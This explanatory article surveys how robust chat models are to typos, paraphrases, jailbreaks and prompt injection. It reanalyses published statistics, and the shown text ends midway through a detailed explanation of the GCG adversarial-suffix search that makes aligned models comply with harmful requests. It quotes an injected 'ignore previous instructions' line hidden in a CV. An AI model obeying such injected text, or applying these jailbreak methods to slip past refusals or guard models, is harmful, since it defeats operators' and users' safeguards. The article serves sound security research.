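# How robust chat models are to adversarial attack, and whether they can be relied on as defences

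## What an attack on a chat model is, and how such models are used as defences

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses some requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. An adversarial input is a text that someone has written or altered to make a model fail, and a model is robust if it keeps working properly on such texts. Robustness matters to anyone who uses a chatbot, but it matters more to those who use chat models as defences, for instance to screen what goes into and comes out of other models.

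*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT was the most robust of the models tested at classifying deliberately altered texts. Five months later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a single string to the end of a request could make ChatGPT and other chat models comply when they would normally refuse. Both findings can be true, but understanding how requires knowing what a chat model does and what each paper counted as a failure.

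### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. Zou and colleagues write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ given the $n$ tokens before it. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

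$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A chat model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next. It produces a refusal the same way it produces any other reply, because an apology is a more likely opening than "Sure, here is how". Any change to the input shifts these probabilities, and an attacker looks for a change that makes the second opening more likely than the apology.

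A model trained only to predict the next token of a web page makes a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several replies to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, the chat model generated replies to a further 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it towards replies that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

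In safety training, developers use the same methods to demonstrate and reward the refusal of harmful requests. This does not delete what the model learned from the web, so a model that refuses to explain something may well still be able to explain it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that attackers can target these later training stages to recover harmful capabilities the model learned earlier.

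Developers also no longer aim only for flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this approach in a growing line of research prompted by findings that refusals can be shallow and brittle. The approach complicates testing, because a reply without an apology may still be safe.

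### Perturbations, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A perturbation is a small change to a text, such as a typo or an added sentence, that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One asks for the best things in "Hog Kong", the other for the best thing in Hong Kong. A person would recognise the typo, but ChatGPT answered that the questions were not equivalent. The failure here is a wrong answer to a harmless question, rather than compliance with a request the model should refuse.

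For images, researchers can set a numerical limit, $\epsilon$, on how far an attacker may shift the input, and then test the model on the worst change within that limit. Text has no equally natural measure of the size of a change. For its benchmark, a standard set of test items, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) discarded word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and had people check that the right answer stayed the same.

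A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model, or the safeguards around it, to allow what they are meant to block. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes one that poses as research for a spy thriller and asks for a disillusioned scientist's notes on making dangerous materials from whatever is to hand. The attacker can rewrite the request this freely, or leave it unchanged and append gibberish, as long as the reply still serves the original purpose. The string that Zou and colleagues added is an adversarial suffix, which is a run of tokens, found by search, that is added to the end of a request to stop the model refusing. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.

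Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. The application usually combines the user's message with a system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever built the application) and often with documents, web pages or emails that the model needs for the task. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that line, it has treated data as an instruction.

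Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat one as the other. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a clean fix, because a model just predicts the next token and has no internal separation between commands and data.

Researchers disagree about where jailbreaks end and injections begin. Nasr and colleagues distinguish them by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's developer, and in an injection an outsider works against the user. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, distinguishes them by mechanism. It defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, and an injection as any hostile text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. By this definition, a customer who talks a shop's support bot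 into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection, even though no outsider is involved. The two can also overlap, since a hidden line in a document may carry a jailbreak. For models in security jobs, the main concern is commands that arrive inside material the model has to read.

### Attack success rate

Cryptographers can prove some systems secure under stated assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so the evidence for a defence comes largely from people trying to break it and counting how often they succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, whose meaning is not obvious from its name.

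For perturbations, Wang and colleagues take the texts that a model classifies correctly in their original form and measure the share it gets wrong after the alteration. A model that guessed at random between two labels would score 50%, so a rate of 45% is slightly better than chance.

Jailbreak studies count something else. They start from a list of harmful requests, apply the attack, and pass each reply to a judge, which may be a person, a search for set phrases or another language model. The judge decides whether the reply meets the original request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the resulting figure is usually the share of requests on which the attacker got what he wanted, however many attempts that took. This makes the number of attempts enormously important. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries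 are independent, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of replies per request in one study, the probability of at least one success is 98%. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on whether the researchers allow one attempt or take the best of many. Both figures are correct, but the higher one applies to an attacker who has time to keep trying.

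The judge makes mistakes too. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that a study with one try per request can expect to report is then

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each actually fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from either. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system, it measures a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. A reader of the published figures would conclude that the second was safer.

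### What the attacker knows, and whether the attacker adapts

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the values it computes internally. The attacker can use these to calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change at each point of the input would change the output, and so which tokens are worth swapping. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because some services reveal the probabilities of the possible next tokens and others only the finished text. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "grey-box" for attacks that fall between white-box and black-box, where the attacker knows, say, the model's design but not its weights.

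Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while the public has only black-box access to ChatGPT. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because an attack built on a model whose weights the attacker has may transfer to one whose weights are secret.

Tests of a defence also differ in whether the attacker can respond to it. In a fixed test, researchers collect attacks beforehand and run the same set against every system. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they treat all systems alike. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues recall an early example in which developers tried to secure their applications by adding a line such as "browsing: disable" to the prompt, and attackers replied with "browsing: enable". A test set collected before the defence was introduced would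 not have included that reply, so the defence would have passed.

In a modern adaptive attack, the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the replies, keeps the prompts that worked best and revises them, over and over. A person, a search program or another language model in training can run this loop. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences first with attacks that took no account of them, and then with attacks that did.

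A person who has never seen a model's weights can still adapt an attack by reading the model's refusals and rewording the request. Adaptation is easy to confuse with access, partly because Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box.

### The defensive jobs

The oldest defence is for the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests. This needs no additional system, but the attacker writes directly to the model that has to refuse him, and one successful jailbreak is enough to get an answer. Refusal also offers little protection against someone who has the model's weights. Instead of writing jailbreak prompts, he can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a separate attack.

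Developers can instead use a guard model, a language model that reads another model's input or output and decides whether to block it. An early example is Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023). *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) describes it as built on the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and trained to classify users' prompts and models' answers as separate tasks, using categories such as "violence and hate" and "criminal planning". An operator can give it a new policy by changing its prompt, without retraining it from scratch. An attacker must then write text that makes the main model comply and also looks harmless to the guard. If the guard reads the answer as well, the attacker may have to get past it twice. But the guard is itself a language model reading text that an attacker wrote, so there is no obvious reason why it should be immune to the attacks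 it is meant to stop. It can also block harmless text, which is called a false positive, and users who encounter too many false positives will go elsewhere or press the operator to loosen the filter.

Chat models also work as detectors, sorting hostile mail, malicious code or false news from the harmless kind. An attacker here wants the model to misclassify a message or program, not to produce forbidden content, so perturbations of the input are a security concern. Wang and colleagues open their ChatGPT study with the example of a malicious user who adds noise to a fake news story until it gets past the detector. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on spam filters, which predate chat models, back to 2008. They also list evasion attacks on detectors of malware, infected PDF files and network intrusions, a field where a detector is useful only if both missed attacks and false alarms are very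 rare. Because chat models follow instructions, the author of a phishing mail can now try including a line that tells the model the mail is safe, as well as the older method of misspelling suspicious words.

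## How well chat models withstand small changes to a text

The main early evidence that chat models are hard to fool comes from a February 2023 study by Jindong Wang and colleagues. They gave ChatGPT and nine other models 1,776 texts that other researchers had written or altered to trip up language models. ChatGPT had the lowest failure rate on all six sets of texts. Its lead is real but smaller than it appears, and part of it has little to do with resisting attack.

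### Where the hostile texts came from

Five of the six sets belong to Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE, which Boxin Wang and colleagues built from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In SST-2, a model decides whether a line from a film review is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. In RTE and MNLI, it decides whether one text follows from another. RTE allows two answers, and MNLI allows a third because it separates contradiction from irrelevance.

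AdvGLUE uses 14 attack methods. Some replace the words that matter most to a model's answer with synonyms or with typos such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others paraphrase the whole sentence or add irrelevant text, such as a random web address. People wrote the remaining examples.

Most of the attack programs need a model to test their alterations on. Boxin Wang's team used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that predate ChatGPT by several years, and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. The team kept a machine-made alteration only if it fooled all three. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on the original answer. On film reviews, the attacks fooled the test models 63% of the time before this filtering, but only 6.5% of the time when counting only the texts that passed as successes. Roughly half or more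 of the texts that reached the human judges failed, because people disagreed about the answer or because the alteration had changed it.

The statements in the sixth set, ANLI, were written by people instead of programs. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and asked for a statement that fit the label but that a model would misjudge. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to ten times in the later rounds. Two other people then checked the label, with a third to break ties. In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model missed this. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the writers to test next. Jindong Wang's team used the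 test set from the third and hardest round.

Each ANLI item is a new, difficult question rather than an altered version of an existing one. A wrong answer shows that the question was hard for the model, but not whether a small change to a text would cause it to make a mistake.

### What ChatGPT scored

The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models received an instruction and a text but no worked examples or training on the task. For film reviews, the instruction asked for "just one word", either "positive" or "negative". AdvGLUE's makers keep its main test set private, so Jindong Wang's team used the small public portion, which has 78 to 148 texts per task. A larger experiment was also difficult because OpenAI did not yet offer programmatic access to ChatGPT.

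Two of the comparison models, DeBERTa-L and BART-L, are small, with about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. For the tasks that test whether one statement follows from another, the team used versions already trained on similar problems. Flan-T5-L and OpenAI's two text-davinci models follow instructions but are not chatbots. The other four are general language models. The table gives each model's attack success rate in per cent, so lower is better.

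| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 148 | 78 | 148 | 81 | 121 | 1,200 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa-L | 66.9 | 39.7 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 |
| BART-L | 56.1 | 62.8 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 48.7 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 40.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 68.6 |
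| GPT-NeoX-20B | 52.7 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 |
| OPT-66B | 47.6 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 60.3 | 58.3 |
| BLOOM | 48.7 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.0 | 28.2 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 55.3 |

Jindong Wang's team still called ChatGPT's absolute performance "far from perfection" and adversarial attack a major threat to any application where safety matters. The fake-news filter in their opening example would be of little use if it misjudged altered stories at these rates, which range from about one in six to more than half. They also pointed out that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for conversation, and that their results give little indication of how robust it is in that use.

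ChatGPT loses its lead in two other tests in the same paper. When translating 30 altered sentences into Chinese, it scored 26.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while text-davinci-003 scored 30.6. On a set of recent product reviews, meant to differ from anything in the training data, ChatGPT only tied with the smaller DeBERTa-L.

Some of the competing models were also very weak. GPT-J and BLOOM have identical figures in all six columns, although BLOOM is almost 30 times larger. This would be unlikely if their answers depended on the texts, so each model probably gave the same answer to nearly everything. Flan-T5-L has the same figures again on QQP, QNLI and RTE. A model that answers this way has failed at the task itself, and beating it shows little about resistance to attack. The paper concedes part of this in a footnote, which explains that the test may disadvantage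 models that can generate any text instead of one of the permitted labels.

Microsoft, where Jindong Wang worked, published the code with a slightly longer results table. It includes T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that failed on 36.5% of the film reviews, while ChatGPT failed on 39.9%. So ChatGPT came first on every task only among the ten models in the paper. Microsoft warns on the same page that the code alone will not reproduce the final results, because the models' outputs vary and someone has to sort out the messy ones by hand.

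### Errors that the attacks did not cause

The attack success rates in the table are almost certainly plain error rates, which combine the mistakes that the alterations caused with those the model would have made anyway. The definition in the paper's appendix, taken from AdvGLUE, counts only texts that the model classified correctly before they were altered. But every one of ChatGPT's figures equals a whole number of errors divided by the full size of the test set: 59 of 148, 14 of 78, 51 of 148, 20 of 81, 39 of 121 and 664 of 1,200. If the texts that ChatGPT misjudged in their original form had been excluded, the denominators would be smaller and the figures would be unlikely to fit so neatly. The definition cannot apply to ANLI at all, since it has no original texts. The row for random guessing fits either reading, because a model that guesses between two labels is wrong half the time whatever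 it answered before.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad test of OpenAI's models, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on AdvGLUE's private test set. With the best prompt tried, the model got 32.6% of the altered texts wrong, compared with 20.9% of the corresponding unaltered texts. The attacks therefore added about 12 percentage points, and the model would have had nearly two-thirds of its error rate without them.

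Small changes to a text raise the error rate much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-3.5's error rate rose from 15.8% to 37.4% on film reviews, but only from 14.6% to 18.0% on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. The 18% that Jindong Wang's team reported for ChatGPT on QQP therefore mostly reflects how well the model compares questions in general.

### How far the small samples can carry the result

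An error rate measured on a few dozen texts is imprecise. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ texts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On QQP, ChatGPT made 14 errors in 78 texts, or 18% plus or minus 8.5 points. The next-best model, text-davinci-002, made 22 errors, or 28% plus or minus 10 points. The 10-point gap is within its margin of error, which is about 13 points if the two results are treated as independent. Because both models were given the same 78 texts, comparing their answers one by one could be more decisive, but that would require knowing which texts each model got wrong.

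Other leads are even narrower. On film reviews, ChatGPT beat Flan-T5-L by a single text. On ANLI, the largest set, it beat BART-L, which has only 407 million parameters, by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

Across the five AdvGLUE tasks combined, ChatGPT made 183 errors in 576 texts (32%), and the runner-up, text-davinci-003, made 248 (43%). The gap of 11 points has a margin of error of about 5.5, so ChatGPT's overall lead over these models is not just luck, though most of its wins on individual tasks could be.

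Models trained specifically for the tasks scored much closer to the chat models. The best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 65.8% on the altered texts, and GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% in *DecodingTrust*. On ANLI, ChatGPT's error rate implies an accuracy of 44.7%, while Nie and colleagues had reached 44.4% in 2019 with a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI's own examples. ChatGPT matched such models with no training on the task, which is still impressive. GPT-3.5 lost about 12 points of accuracy when the texts were altered, while the leaderboard model lost about 27.

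But that last comparison is somewhat unfair to models like BERT and RoBERTa, since most of AdvGLUE's machine-made texts were selected because they fooled those two. ChatGPT faced only attacks that had not been adapted to its own weaknesses.

### Attacks aimed closer to ChatGPT

*DecodingTrust*, by Boxin Wang's team, addressed this problem by generating new texts against newer models. The team's programs searched for word changes that shifted the probability a model assigned to each possible answer. They could not run this search directly on OpenAI's models, so they ran it on three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts, which they called AdvGLUE++.

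GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 78% on the original AdvGLUE to 56% on the texts made against Alpaca, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67% to 49%. So part of their apparent robustness on the original came from facing attacks built for a different kind of model.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, though. GPT-4 did better on the new film reviews than on the old ones, scoring 77% against 70%. Its biggest fall was on QQP, from 92% to 23%, where random guessing would score 50%. Either the alterations misled GPT-4 very consistently, or the test's assumed answers were no longer right for many of the altered question pairs. Since human judges rejected so many machine-made texts when AdvGLUE was being built, the second explanation deserves some weight.

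The team also tested a simple defence by warning the model in the prompt that an adversary might have added typos, bad grammar or odd synonyms, and asking it to ignore them. The warning made no significant difference.

An application usually combines one fixed instruction with many different texts, so a flaw in the instruction can spoil every answer. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 4,788 altered instructions across eight kinds of task. The alterations included typos, substituted words, irrelevant additions and the phrasing of a non-native speaker. In a human study, at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable. The benchmark was first called PromptBench, a name now used for a software library for evaluating models (*PromptBench*, 2023).

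To separate the effect of an attack from ordinary errors, Zhu and colleagues measured the relative drop in performance:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. On this measure, ChatGPT no longer ranked first. Its average drop was 0.18, compared with 0.13 for T5-large and 0.08 for UL2, two older Google models that are not chatbots. The open chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna did worst, with drops of 0.51 and 0.69. GPT-4 also had a drop of 0.08, but its test was easier. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so it received the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT, and such instructions transferred poorly between models.

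It is hard to conclude from these results that conversational training itself makes models robust. In a direct comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 generally withstood changes better than the plain version. Yet some chat models were far more fragile than older models without that training. The design of the instruction also mattered, since adding three worked examples reduced the average drop from about 0.33 to 0.21.

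*In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023) comes closest to the definition in Jindong Wang's appendix. It took 65 questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and altered each one until the answer changed, with up to ten tries per question for most methods. Swapping letters changed the answers to all the yes-or-no questions, but to only 12% of those about a longer passage. Automatic paraphrasing changed the answers to 86% of the questions from ARC, a set of school science problems. That is probably six questions out of seven, since the other rates for ARC are also multiples of one-seventh.

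The study is best known for showing that changing a single letter can change ChatGPT's answer. Asked to complete a sentence about how "birds carrying away fruit assists the tree", ChatGPT chose the correct option, "reproduce". When the researchers changed "assists" to "assist", it chose "conquer". But ChatGPT was choosing its words partly at random, so the changed letter may not always have caused the wrong answer. If it gets a question wrong one time in ten without any attack, it has a 65% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in ten tries.

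Some of the paraphrases also changed the question. One reduced the sentence about birds and fruit to "bird helps the tree", and the researchers counted ChatGPT's answer, "fertilize", as a failure. Without the mention of fruit, that answer is not obviously wrong.

Replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list succeeded only 0.4% of the time on average. The researchers then prompted ChatGPT to give a confidence score for each possible answer, and used the scores to find the words that mattered most. This raised the success rate of word substitution to 38%. A model that resists a fixed list of synonyms can therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses its responses to choose which words to replace.

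### What has changed since 2023

Newer models make fewer mistakes on altered texts, but largely because they make fewer mistakes on all texts. This was already true of GPT-4. In *DecodingTrust*, its accuracy was 11 points higher than GPT-3.5's on the altered AdvGLUE texts, but it was also more than 8 points higher on the unaltered ones. The attacks still lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 9 points, compared with about 12 for GPT-3.5.

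Typos still make chat models less accurate, and reasoning step by step can raise a model's accuracy without removing that weakness. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with and without typos. On school mathematics problems without typos, GPT-4o got 42% right when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. Swapping letters in the problems lowered the step-by-step score by 20 points to 70%, which was still far above the score for direct answers on clean text. On the other three datasets, reasoning step by step gave no consistent advantage over answering directly.

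*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that reasoning models often correct the typos in a problem before solving it. In one condition, 67.3% of responses from Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, contained a rewritten version of the problem. Some of these rewrites introduced errors or left out something important, and the model then reasoned about the wrong problem. Qwen3 was also less likely to rewrite the text when the noise was invisible, which is the kind an attacker might prefer.

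Larger models are not reliably more robust. In *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost the most accuracy on one reasoning test, almost 10%, while some smaller models improved slightly. This doesn't show that the smaller models handle typos better, since a model that starts with low accuracy has little accuracy to lose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables still lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, though missing spaces did less harm.

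*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal problems with typos in every second, third or fourth word. All three did worse than on clean text, by uneven amounts that might be enough to change their ranking. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and few people make that many typos. But an attacker can add as many as the reader will tolerate, and a ranking based on clean text may then be a poor guide to which model to use.

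Results on paraphrasing appear to differ. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 of its items and found that failure rates barely changed. In one part of the test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, which is only four items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four open models abandon a position when someone argues against it, and found only moderate agreement between the results for different wordings of the same challenge.

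The two studies measure different things. Rewording the items can change which ones a model gets wrong yet leave its failure rate at 36%, because the new failures are offset by items it now gets right. A stable failure rate is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it gives little assurance to someone who relies on a model to block a particular message, since a hostile sender can reword the message until it gets through.

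Reasoning has no consistent effect on how well models withstand paraphrasing either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Rewording the instruction should not change the score, but it often did. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady. Putting the question in several different wordings and combining the answers consistently reduced both the inconsistency and the error, but it requires running the model several times for each judgement.

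These newer studies concentrate on typos and paraphrases, so the evidence on irrelevant additions is older, and it is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that extra sentences at the end of an instruction hardly affected ChatGPT. *DecodingTrust* instead appended phrases such as "and true is true" to the text that the model had to judge, and found error rates of 50% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for GPT-4. Those are again total error rates, on tasks that the models found difficult without any additions, so the effect of the additions must be smaller.

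## Universal adversarial suffixes: how they are found and how far they transfer

Typos and paraphrases made ChatGPT answer harmless questions wrongly. Getting a chat model to write something its developer has trained it to withhold is a different task, and at first nobody could automate it reliably. People could talk ChatGPT into misbehaving, for instance by posing as researchers who needed examples of harmful text, but in June 2023 the available search programs still failed on most attempts. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) suspected that the programs failed because they were weak rather than because the models were robust. A month later Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published a search program that worked.

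### Why the first searches failed

Carlini and colleagues tested two programs, ARCA and GBDA, that search for up to 30 tokens to add to a conversation so that the model produces a particular toxic word or short phrase. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question and 6% when they came before it. GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time. Against GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time.

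These results don't establish that safety training works or that Vicuna has no adversarial prompts, because the attacks often miss solutions that exist. The researchers tested the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions. To build these, they put up to a million different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but an opening bracket just before the name can make the model close the bracket instead. The attack then had to find a sequence that made GPT-2 produce the rare token. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA failed on more than two-thirds.

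The researchers also had some evidence that solutions exist. Some chat models accept images, and an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, which is impossible with a word. When the researchers optimised an image this way, all four models they tested produced the chosen toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better search would do the same with text alone. This was plausible but not certain, because an image may put a model into internal states that no sequence of words can produce.

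### The search for a suffix

Zou and colleagues call their method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged, adds 20 tokens after it, and then improves those tokens one swap at a time.

To find a suffix, the attacker needs a number that measures how close the model is to complying. The researchers used the probability that the reply opens with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, because once a model has written that opening, the most likely continuation is usually the answer. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor measure, because there are many ways to write an answer and each fits only one request. The opening has to include the restatement because a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would also produce a "Sure", followed by a joke.

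The loss, which the search tries to make as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability of this opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the $H$-token target opening. The loss is 13.8 if the model gives the opening a probability of one in a million, and 0.69 if the probability is one in two.

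The simplest search would try every possible swap and keep the best. The number of swaps is the length of the suffix times the size of the vocabulary. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows

$$20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$$

single swaps, and testing each one means running the model. That is the cost of changing one token once. Five hundred such steps would take 320 million runs. Trying every possible suffix is hopeless, since there are $32{,}000^{20}$ of them, or about $10^{90}$.

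GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of this work. Inside the model, each token starts out as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the chosen token is one and all the others are zero. Real text never contains anything between zero and one, but the model's arithmetic works just as well with fractions. An attacker who has the weights can therefore calculate how the loss would respond if each entry rose slightly. For the token at position $i$, with one-hot vector $e_{x_i}$, this is the gradient

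$$g = \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from one to zero and raises another from zero to one, so the estimated change in the loss is $g_b - g_a$. A single gradient calculation gives such an estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. For each of the 20 positions, it takes the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process with the new suffix. The method is called "greedy" because at each step it makes the best swap it has tested, without planning ahead. Over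 500 steps it tests 256,000 candidates, fewer than the simple search would need for its first step.

GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, a 2020 program that also used gradients to shortlist swaps. AutoPrompt picked one position at each step and tested swaps only there, whereas GCG considers all positions at once, with the same number of model runs. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much difference this change made.

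### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix found this way is only optimised for one request on one model. To make it universal, the researchers searched for a single suffix $p$ that lowers the total loss over many requests, and to make it transfer they added up the losses over several models as well:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}^{(k)}_j\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\right)$$

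In this formula, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of $m$ requests, $k$ runs over the models, and the bars mean that the suffix follows the request. Each request has its own target opening. The program also adds up the gradients, after limiting their size so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on all the requests so far, which gave better results than starting with all $m$.

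Adding up gradients from several models is easy if the models share a vocabulary, because each gradient entry then refers to the same token in every model. The models the team used, two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco (another open chat model), shared one.

Summing the loss over requests and models favours swaps that lower it for almost all of them. A swap that exploits a quirk of one request or model lowers only one term of the sum, so the search will usually choose a swap that lowers many. The final suffix therefore probably relies on something the requests and models have in common, which other models may share. In a run on four models, however, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss was still falling slowly. The suffix had begun to fit those four models in particular.

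### Success on open models

The team measured success on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote with 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings. An attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply with a request, or if it reproduces a string exactly. The table gives success rates in per cent on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
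|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 exact strings, one search each | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| 100 requests, one search each | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| 25 requests, one shared suffix | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| 100 new requests, same shared suffix | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

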